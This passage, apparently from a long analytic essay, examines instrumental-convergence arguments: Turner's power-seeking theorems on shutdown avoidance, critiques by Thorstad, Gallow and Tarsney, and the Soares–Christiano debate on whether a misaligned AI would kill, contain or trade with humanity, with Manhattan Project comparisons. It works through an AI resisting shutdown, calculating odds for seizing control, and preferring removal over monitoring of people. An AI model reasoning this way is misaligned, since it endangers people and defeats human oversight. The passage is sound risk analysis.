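A reward function can be rearranged so that the same rewards go to different states. Under this definition, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one we start with, at least as many of its rearrangements agree with the comparison as disagree. An even split is enough, which is far below the 90 per cent in Arbital's test.

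To keep the count simple, suppose the agent can stay in any of the four inner states, two in each room. We can ignore the starting point and the entrances because a very patient agent only passes through them. Five different rewards, say the numbers 1 to 5, can be assigned to the four states and shutdown in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The agent settles wherever the 5 is. Shutdown has the 5 in 24 of the arrangements, so shutting down is best in a fifth of them and staying on is best in the other 96.

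The two rooms tie in this version, at 48 arrangements each. If we restore the state in the left-hand room where the agent can't stay, the right-hand room is best in 56 arrangements, the left-hand room in 30 and shutdown in 28, with ties in the remaining six. The left-hand room does worse because the 5 sometimes falls on that state. If the state beside it has a 1, the agent averages 3 per step by going back and forth, which is less than it would get by staying in a state with a 4.

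The general theorem compares two actions, one of which gives the agent more options. Those options must include a copy of everything the agent could do after the other action, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set of options into part of the larger one. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states concerned. Under these conditions, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the other action, at every discount rate. The proof uses the same swap. Whenever going left, the action with fewer options, is strictly better than going right, exchanging the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes going right strictly better. Each arrangement that favours going left therefore has its own partner that favours going right, so going left can't be strictly better in more than half of the arrangements.

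Few environments contain such exact copies, but Turner and colleagues prove a second theorem that applies more widely, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. These agents tend not to end up in any particular state, and since they can't leave shutdown once they enter it, they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost ends the game, while moving away leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes open. Moving away is best for most reward functions, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

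The option that gives more power isn't always the best one for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east to one with a power of 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. Similarly, we can reach more places from a railway station than from a bus stop, but the station is out of the way for most errands in town.

The count includes every agent that only wants to stand in a certain corner. If we know that an agent's goal is hard, we often don't need the count. An agent rewarded only for the existence of whole-brain emulation will lose that reward if it shuts down early, unless somebody else finishes the job. It therefore has a reason to stay on, regardless of what other agents want. But we can't use the theorem to predict which room it will enter. If the only route to emulation runs through the smaller room, the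 agent will go there, however many states the larger room has.

Options are also useless to an agent that can't find them. Turner and colleagues imagine two doors. The first leads to two final states that are easy to reach. The second leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of more than anyone could ever try. The formal definition gives the second door more power, though an ordinary agent would do better with the first. They therefore define a second version of power, based on the best policy the agent knows. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy states across both doors averages 3/4, and one that can reach all five states averages 5/6. Few action sequences lead to a hard-to-reach state, so an agent with a hard goal may gain more from learning and better planning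 than from choosing any particular door.

### Agents that fall short of the best policy

In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to *retargetable* decision-makers, which aim at different outcomes if someone changes their settings. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that a wide range of such procedures tend to seek power, and that useful methods of training AI are often retargetable. The simplified count shows why the agent doesn't have to be optimal. An agent that settled in the state with the lowest reward would still shut down in only 24 of the 120 arrangements, because shutdown is as likely to be assigned the 1 as the 5. The thesis also reports that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. If there were 99 states besides shutdown, for example, only 1 per cent of arrangements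 would favour shutdown. Developers with hard goals have a particular reason to want retargetable systems, because they can point the same system at one difficult problem after another. But they choose the settings on purpose, so the share of all possible settings that lead to power-seeking is a poor guide to which ones they will choose.

### From keeping options open to catastrophe

Thorstad names the two claims in Bostrom's definition and adds a third. *Goal Realization* is the claim that things like power would help with many different goals, and *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Most people want to be paid every month, but hardly any want to rule the world, partly because it doesn't appeal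 to them. Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish it.

His first challenge is *premise shifting*. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't argue for this at length. Power in their sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to save the whales. They acknowledge they don't yet understand if, when or why agents that seek this kind of power disempower others.

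Thorstad is right about the gap. The gap is easier to fill when the goal is hard, since a long project uses more material and gives other people more time to interfere. But that argument depends on facts about materials and rivals, as in the model of an agent indifferent to the region where people live, rather than on the number of options.

Thorstad's second challenge is *threat durability*, meaning that a danger is less worrying if we can easily remove it. He replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

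Suppose the simplified count keeps shutdown and the four room states and adds 20 states in Dreamland. The 25 states all have different rewards, and each is equally likely to have the highest. The best state is therefore in Dreamland in 20 out of 25 cases, or 80 per cent. It is one of the room states in 16 per cent and shutdown in 4 per cent. If Dreamland replaces shutdown, as in Thorstad's version, the best state is in Dreamland in 20 out of 24 cases, or about 83 per cent.

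If this count predicts behaviour, we could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are much alike and value all 20 states about equally. If it valued them exactly equally, they would count as a single state, and Dreamland would be best in only one arrangement out of six. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But anyone who gives it has stopped predicting behaviour by counting states, so they can no longer argue that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

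This seems a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast, because the answer depends on how finely we divide up the world. But that choice doesn't change what an agent with a hard goal would do. Counting sheep will never bring about whole-brain emulation, so an agent that wanted only emulation would ignore Dreamland whether it had 20 states or 20 million.

The last challenge, *motivational inertness*, is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2. It will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its values favour staying on. The rearrangements would matter if the agent had got its values by luck, so that slightly different training could easily have given it others. Thorstad doubts that a capable learner's values depend on luck to this extent. He values helping an old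 lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had these the other way round. Adding other possible crimes, such as blackmailing or murdering her, increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

Turner and colleagues had noted that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Turner makes a similar criticism of counting plans in a 2026 essay. But values that aren't random can still be unsafe. Developers who want whole-brain emulation will probably train a system to persist through long tasks, which favours values that give it a reason to stay switched on. They can also train it to accept shutdown. The theorem doesn't model training, so we can't use it to predict which influence would be stronger.

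Thorstad is optimistic partly because of how language models respond to questions about ethics. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is some evidence against treating a model's values as a random rearrangement. However, an answer to a leading question is weak evidence of what a model would do halfway through a difficult task.

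### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that even if an AI's goals are as good as random, this supports little of Bostrom's list. Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes a superintelligent agent called Sia, who has some degree of desire for every complete way the world could go, including her own actions. Her desires are random in three respects. We don't expect any one outcome to satisfy her more than another, her desire for each is as likely to be above the average as below it, and knowing how much she wants one doesn't help us predict how much she wants the others.

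It follows that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action. When she has more than two options, she is somewhat biased towards those that leave less to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages vary less than single outcomes do. Suppose she can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and her desires for all four follow the same bell curve. Each certain option is then best about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance, and improving one's own mind may well leave more.

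Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will soon choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her choose the second. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever prize she now prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, the second prize with altered desires. If her present desires for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she will prefer to keep her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues, however, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The disagreement matters more for hard goals than for easy ones, since a project that takes decades gives people many more chances to change the agent's goals.

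Finally, Sia prefers choices that lead to more choices. Suppose we offer her a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends as soon as she takes one. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits 90 per cent of the time.

But this bias can favour risking death over staying alive. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, she has 11 possible plans, one for each number of rounds from zero to ten, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. Gallow concludes that if Sia chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal. Yet a plan to play all ten rounds gives her only a 16 per cent chance of survival.

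Sia behaves strangely because random desires are as likely to favour worlds in which she is dead as worlds in which she is alive. But someone who wanted to invent whole-brain emulation would have a good reason not to play. Easy goals can also make the standard instrumental steps pointless. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk.

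A commenter on the draft objected that Gallow had compared individual plans, when instrumental convergence is about classes of plans. One plan might consist of a million small changes to the world. Another might begin with improving technology, followed by 999,999 larger changes. Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, but nearly all of her best plans might still begin with improving technology.

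Suppose you have ten days to reach a town somewhere along a 900-kilometre road. You can walk 20 kilometres a day, or spend the first day getting a bicycle and then ride 100 kilometres a day. Walking takes you at most 200 kilometres, so if the town is equally likely to be anywhere along the road, there is a 78 per cent chance that you need the bicycle. If you know that the town is more than 200 kilometres away, you are certain to need it. Knowing that a goal is hard similarly makes it more likely that you need a resource, provided you also know that the resource would help.

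Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes have opposite effects here. More plans may begin with the new technology, because it gives Sia more choices, but those plans also leave more to chance. He didn't know which effect would be larger. The commenter answered that we can make the environment completely predictable and give Sia the same number of actions either way, so that neither bias applies. The objection seems correct, and it limits what Gallow's result about pairs of plans can show. It doesn't affect his warning that one step can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

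Other readers questioned the assumption that desires are random. We would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly, but Gallow assumes that its desire for one world is independent of its desire for another. The sheep in Dreamland raise the same difficulty. One reader added that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that actual training produces, and nobody can find that by counting possibilities.

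### Comparing positions by what an agent could bring about

Tarsney uses a more general model, in which choices and chance events lead through a branching tree to a final outcome. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each possible outcome. At any point in the tree, each strategy the agent could adopt leads to a lottery, but not every lottery is available. Tarsney says that an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

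His *random agent* maximises the expected value of a utility function about which we know almost nothing. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high score, we can't rule out any pattern of scores, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. When two options are equally good, it picks one at random. Tarsney proves how such an agent will choose between two positions, for four different meanings of "wider":

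| What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | More than 50 per cent |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room for improvement in every direction | Practically certain |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and at least one more | At least 50 per cent |
| A relabelled copy, with room for improvement in every direction | More than 50 per cent |

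Survival fits this scheme well. A dead agent can no longer influence anything, so it has only one lottery left. A living agent can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power may also fit, if they make an agent more effective at everything, but he calls this connection more tenuous. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so the first two rows of the table don't apply to them.

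He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome 25 per cent likely, leaving each of the others at about 8 per cent.

An agent that is easy to please likes nine outcomes equally and dislikes one. It can be sure of getting an outcome it likes from the first position, and has a chance of about 92 per cent from the second. An agent that is hard to please likes only one outcome, and its chance of getting it is about 11 per cent from the first position and 25 per cent from the second. Neither position gives both agents more power, so we can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

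A planner that values only a narrow, hard-to-reach state is hard to please in this sense, so we can predict that it will take the second position. Being able to prevent one particular disaster is of little use to it unless that disaster would stop it from reaching its goal.

Tarsney's results are most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no other position could serve its goals better. Something close to absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents that maximise expected utility will be tempted by it, unless they would have to give up too much to get it or already have very good prospects without it.

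An agent with a hard goal has more reason to seize power because its prospects without that power are poor. Suppose near-absolute power would give an agent a 99 per cent chance of completing its task, and a failed attempt to gain this power would mean certain failure at the task. If the agent would otherwise succeed nine times in ten, it should attempt to take control only if the attempt has a better than 91 per cent chance of working. If it would otherwise succeed once in a thousand, a chance of slightly more than one in 990 is enough. These figures assume that the agent cares only about completing the task and that power would help, which it wouldn't if the task were to travel faster than light.

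Tarsney expects that we can learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many competing powers like our own. Even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Trying to get more power is usually risky, and it can require giving up things they want, such as a quiet private life.

An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney thinks this possibility would remove the guarantee in the second row of the table, since the dislike could be arbitrarily strong. He suggests that the general tendency might still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. Developers do know something about the systems they train, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

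He also doesn't claim that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree. In his sense, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. One person's power to get a particular pizza depends on the others' inability to prevent it only when people want different things and won't give way.

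## People as resources and as threats

A planner that fears interference from people could remove the threat without killing anyone, for example by locking a door, signing a treaty or moving out of reach. So even if plans for hard goals tend to remove threats, Bensinger's conclusion that they kill everyone needs another step. Either killing people must work better than other ways of preventing interference, or their bodies and surroundings must be worth taking as resources.

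Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people would be both resources and threats to an AI. He assumes the AI is far more capable than humanity and indifferent to all sentient life, including people.

Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning everything alive on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same ground. The AI could do this only once, and it could get far more energy by mining asteroids or surrounding the sun with solar collectors. Soares argues that it could do both, as long as burning the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to extract. The AI might even kill people without touching their bodies, because the Earth would freeze if it kept the sun's light for itself.

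Like Bensinger, Soares counts people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to make everything it builds safe against whatever people produce next. He adds in a footnote that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them all while they try to evade it.

In their 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that has little use for people and seeks "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes," as quoted in Lawfare. The central points on the online supplement's page *Resources for Chapter 5* are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. The argument needs both points, because someone who cares about a pet dog keeps it even though it isn't the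 most efficient solution to many problems.

### A trillionth of the resources

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote the most detailed reply to Soares's essay, in the comments. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer to 50 per cent than 99 per cent. His main complaint was that Soares hadn't asked how much the AI would gain by killing them.

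Christiano guessed that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the gain would come from saving time, because keeping the Earth fit for people would slow the AI's industrial growth, probably by closer to a month than a year. A month is very little to a civilisation that expects to spread through space. He also argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humanity, and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent AI police officers to every human, which would take little energy compared with what a human body uses.

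If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very slight preference for doing so would decide the matter. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total, and that we spend much more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods most of us don't believe in. His estimates are guesses, but they could be badly wrong without affecting the argument much. If sparing people took a thousand times more resources, the equivalent would still be only $100,000 a year for the whole world. He acknowledges that a slight preference for people to be dead would be just as decisive.

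Soares replied that he hadn't thought much about the question and had only meant to collect some basic points. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved version of us, which he didn't count as letting us live. Another commenter warned that telling people they will almost certainly be killed would be deceptive if the speaker didn't believe it. Soares called the discussion off-topic and added a sentence at the top of the essay saying it was about an AI with no concern for humanity at all. He also acknowledged that the essay's point alone was "not enough to carry the argument" that we will probably all die. That argument also requires that AI is unlikely to care about us, which he believes but didn't try to prove there. The commenter answered that even an indifferent AI might keep people for trade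 or science.

In a later discussion with Christiano, Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. By then they disagreed mainly about what an AI would value. Christiano argued that humans are the only example we have of a smart mind, and that we devote more than a millionth of our resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. He thought it strange to be confident that AI systems would have a million times less kindness. Soares answered that there are many ways to care about someone's preferences, and that most of them would go badly for us. But after the discussion he leaned somewhat more towards the view that an AI with random values would keep existing people around and warp them to suit itself, rather than kill them, though he wasn't sure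 what he would finally conclude.

### Caring in the wrong way

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, develops this answer. Suppose an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its training, and one of them is for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish that takes little energy, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might decide that nearly all living things count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences would also interfere, so an AI that wanted to conserve people might still alter us, much as people who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

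These examples are a good reason to doubt that a slight preference would give us a pleasant future, but a weaker reason to expect everyone to die. Leaving people alive is much less demanding than helping them flourish, and several of the supplement's own examples end with people alive in a world they would dislike. Christiano made a similar point in the later discussion, arguing that someone who wants to help another creature will normally try something else if they see that it hates the proposed help. This assumes that the AI cares what people think of the help, and Soares doubts that it would.

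Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares counts the destruction of people's bodies as death even if the AI stores a record of their brains and somebody revives them later. Someone who also counts drastic editing of people as death will expect more deaths than someone who counts only the destruction of bodies, even if the two agree about what the AI will do.

### Four ways to deal with people

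A planner that wants to stop people from interfering has at least four options, and the following success rates for them are invented.

| What the planner does | Chance of reaching its goal |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alone and takes no precautions | 90 per cent |
| Trades with them, and pays them not to build a rival | 95 per cent |
| Contains them, by seizing their advanced computer chips and watching for attempts to make more | 98.9 per cent |
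| Removes them | 99 per cent |

A system that only maximises its chance of success would kill eight billion people to raise that chance by a tenth of a percentage point.

Now suppose the planner gives success a value of 1 and people's survival a value of *s*, and that people survive under every option except removal. Removal scores 0.99 and containment scores 0.989 + *s*, so the planner contains people if *s* is greater than 0.001. If Christiano is right about the resources needed to guard against people, the real gap between the two options' chances of success is far smaller than 0.001, and a much smaller *s* would be enough.

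But valuing people's survival, however highly, will never lead this planner to trade with them or leave them alone, because containment also keeps them alive and works more often. The planner would trade only if it also valued people's freedom at more than 0.039, 39 times the value at which it spares their lives. Leaving them alone would lose it another five points. An AI with a slight preference for our survival is therefore likely to keep us alive under guard. In a footnote to the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside it were happy.

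The four percentages depend on facts about the world, such as how well people can hide a computer and how good the planner's technology is, while *s* depends on the planner's values. Soares makes several claims about the world, including that the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract and that killing people is easier than monitoring them. From these we can work out which option is best for an indifferent planner. To conclude that a particular AI will kill us, we also need to know that its *s* is smaller than the gap between removal and the best alternative.

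Some of his readers disputed the claims about the world. One thought it would be very easy to take away everyone's computer chips without killing them, and that people without chips would be no serious threat. Another suggested destroying human technology, since eight billion people without it would not build a superintelligence any time soon, but noted that this might be just as bad for the majority, who depend on global supply chains. A third argued that a superintelligence should worry more about its own successors than about anything humans could build, because it would be much better than us at building them. Someone replied that it could face both problems at once.

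### While the planner still needs people

The percentages would be very different for an AI that depended on human workers to run its power stations and make its chips. Suppose removing people gave it a 20 per cent chance of success, because the machines would soon break down, and containing them gave it 60 per cent, because people under guard work badly and may sabotage the equipment. If leaving them alone gave it 70 per cent and trading with them gave it 90 per cent, even a success maximiser would trade.

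A success maximiser that traded with people for their labour would stop when it no longer needed the workers. As robots took over their jobs, the chances would move towards those in the table, and removing people would again give the higher chance of success. A success maximiser that foresaw this might plan from the start to trade with people first and kill them later. Even before then, an AI that depended on a hundred thousand engineers would have a reason to protect them and whoever supplied them, but not necessarily anyone else.

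One of Soares's commenters expected the period of dependence to last longer, because an AI would first build things people can't build at all and keep using our existing infrastructure while replacing it was not the best use of its effort. Meanwhile, trade might make human society much more productive, and so more worth keeping. The commenter still thought it very likely that an AI with complete control and no concern for us would eventually take the sun apart.

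Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are kept because some people like them. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI will stop trading with us once it can rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

A common reply relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle in economics that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The AI would do the work where its lead is greatest and pay people to do the rest. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that this doesn't guarantee people enough to eat. Suppose a person's work is worth $10 a day to the AI, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth $50 a day if used for machines. The AI gains more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it gains even more by taking the land and energy.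 The principle only compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't cover cases where one party can remove the other.

Christiano expects killing people to be most useful to a weak AI, which may have trouble finding another way to make sure they aren't a threat, or may kill to carry out threats meant to make people back down. A very powerful AI would have the resources to guard them instead. So an AI that needs people's work but is threatened by their resistance has reasons both to keep them alive and to kill some of them, and we can't tell from its overall ability which reasons are stronger.

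### When a slight preference is too slight

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to quantify these possibilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent.

Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably use well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs will have at least a small motive to do so, because they care a little or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive won't be enough. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that people survive the AIs' industrial growth for this reason. The rest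 of the danger comes mainly from killing that helps the AIs take over or keep power, which a small motive would do little to prevent.

A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70 per cent to 12. The reader didn't dispute how much an AI would give up by sparing people, so the difference comes from a disagreement about what AIs will value.

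An AI might never get round to acting on a small motive, since people and organisations are bad at carrying out very minor priorities even when they take little effort. It might also be too impatient to act on one. If an AI values everything 1 per cent less for each month it has to wait, a month's delay loses it 1 per cent of the total, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. But Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are also less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal with people.

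Sparing people can also mean giving up much more when the AI has a rival. If every AI grows a few days faster, together they gain almost nothing, but an AI that grows a few days faster than the others may end up with a much larger share. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to get so far ahead that any such conflict would be short.

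Suppose two AIs each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one slows down to keep the Earth liveable, its chance falls to 30 per cent. That drop of 20 percentage points is 200 times the gap between containment and removal in the table. Slowing down alone may not even save anyone, because the other AI's factories could still ruin the climate. If both slow down equally, each is back at 50 per cent and people survive. Two AIs that cared only slightly about us would both prefer this outcome, but each would be tempted to speed up unless it could check that the other was keeping to the agreement to slow down.

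Killing people would not remove a rival AI that already exists, although it might deprive the rival of workers. Peace between AIs would not guarantee our safety either. One of Soares's readers remarked that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and forget to include humanity. Another answered that AIs could trade with humans too. They would have reason to do so only as long as people could offer something the AIs couldn't more easily take. After that, we would be included only if at least one of the AIs wanted us to be.

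## The atomic bomb and the human genome: plans made by people

The only completed plans for very hard technological goals that anyone can inspect were made by people. A reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* cited such plans in an objection to Bensinger. The reader argued that people built today's airlines and microprocessor industry while life gradually got better. The reader thought a hunter-gatherer who heard about these industries would wrongly assume that bringing together so much research, material and labour required enslaving a large part of society and killing whoever got in the way.

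Two people replied that the comparison failed. One said this was because humans have always depended on one another, whereas an advanced AI would not depend on us. The other, apparently Bensinger, said it was because humans have human values. He denied that he was arguing from an inability to imagine a peaceful route. He also doubted that a hunter-gatherer would have been so gloomy, since fire and spears had only improved his life. On this view, we can't draw reassurance about AI systems from plans made by people, because AI systems' plans come from a different distribution.

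The two replies lead us to expect different things from history. If people hold back because they need one another's cooperation, they should treat anyone they can coerce much worse, whereas if they hold back because they share values, even powerless people should be fairly safe. There is plenty of evidence against relying on shared values alone. For example, Germany built the V-2, the first ballistic missile, with slave labour from concentration camps. The hunter-gatherer's guess was therefore reasonable, even though it would have been wrong about airlines.

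### Money, power and land for the bomb

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its main difficulty was industrial, because a bomb needs either plutonium, which engineers have to make in a reactor, or uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The project spent about $2.2 billion, according to an official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that, of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, 63 per cent went to the uranium complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 21 per cent to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb.

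General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, didn't know which process would produce enough material, so he built plants for three unproven processes at once and skipped the usual pilot plants. He added a fourth process when the uranium plants ran into trouble. The project also spent $27 million on heavy-water plants as a back-up for its reactors, and made little use of the heavy water. Similarly, a success maximiser buys tickets for two flights in case one is cancelled.

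In August 1945, its peak month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 0.9 per cent of the national total of roughly 22.7 billion. Reed reports this in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, after checking national statistics and the Army's own history of the project. The best-known figure, one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, is wrong. Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, gave that figure, and Gosling's official history repeats it. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the regional utility's capacity, which was about an eighth.

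The project also took a little under 1 per cent of American war spending. This is a huge amount for one enterprise, but far from gathering "as many resources as possible", which Bensinger says makes a plan likelier to succeed. The rest of the war effort needed the same materials. When the project couldn't get enough copper for its magnets, it borrowed 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge*. It also looked abroad for uranium. The Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) covers the Combined Development Trust, a special agency for controlling ore.

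The project was most coercive when it took land. The Army acquired 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge, where 1,000 families lived. Officials began putting notices on people's doors in November 1942, and the Army had removed most of the families by mid-February 1943. According to an account from the Nuclear Museum, residents got just a few weeks to leave.

Hanford was much larger, at more than 400,000 acres, but only about 1,500 people lived there. The Army also had more time. According to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Site Acquisition*, officials put off compulsory purchase and tried to buy land directly, partly so that farmers could harvest their crops. The owners organised anyway and complained to Congress. In June 1943, President Roosevelt asked whether the plant could go somewhere else. Groves told the Secretary of War that no other site in the country was as good, and the plant stayed at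 Hanford.

The owners had more success in court, where sympathetic juries often awarded them more than they had asked for. Even so, the final bill was not much above the first estimate of $5.1 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the project's spending. If the courts had made the Army pay ten times that estimate, the whole project would have cost only 2 or 3 per cent more. Paying people properly for their land therefore barely reduced the project's chance of success, so the alignment tax on that part of the plan was tiny. But the law only affected the price, and owners could not refuse to leave.

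### Workers who could quit

The hunter-gatherer expected enslavement, but the American project did very little of that. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a postwar personnel report that puts the workforce at 125,310 at its peak in the summer of 1944, but records more than 600,000 hires by the end of 1946. Hires far exceeded the peak workforce because people kept leaving. Average turnover among construction workers at Hanford was 20 per cent a month, and three resigned for every one fired. Those who resigned left because of illness, better jobs or miserable conditions. At Oak Ridge, a contractor held a "Stay on the job" rally.

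In one small exception, the Army brought in prisoners from a federal penitentiary to pick the crops on Hanford farms it had emptied before the harvest.

The Soviet Union was a different planner with much the same task. Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000 people for the Soviet bomb project, and he suspects that fewer of them could quit. Prisoners from the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps, did much of the mining and construction. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union was poorer, the war had devastated it, and its scientists benefited from espionage and from knowing that a bomb would work. Still, the Americans finished first without forced labour on this scale, so the task can't have required it. This supports Turner's view that we have to know something about the planner.

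### Secrecy and who could interfere

Groves kept the project secret mainly to stop Germany and others from learning about it, but secrecy also gave him more control at home. Gosling writes that it let the project's leaders make decisions with "little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". As long as the White House supported him, Groves could count on money. Many of his workers didn't know what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

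This is a fairly clear case of a plan for a hard goal gaining control and reducing interference. It didn't require hurting anyone, but it excluded people who might have caught a dangerous mistake. In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had the first reactor built under a sports stadium in Chicago without telling Groves or the project's executive committee. When they found out, they worried about a runaway chain reaction in a crowded city. Groves and a group of scientists spent several days reviewing the danger, decided it was small, and let the experiment go ahead. The residents of Chicago had no say, so their safety depended on the care and competence of the planners.

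### Raids on a rival that had given up

After chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, Germany started a uranium programme in 1939. The first American countermeasure was to stop publishing results. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* credits the refugee physicist Leo Szilard with persuading scientists in the United States to do this. In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly ruled out graphite as a *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. The correct result wasn't in the journals, so the Germans kept relying on heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Only one plant, at Vemork in occupied Norway, made it in quantity.

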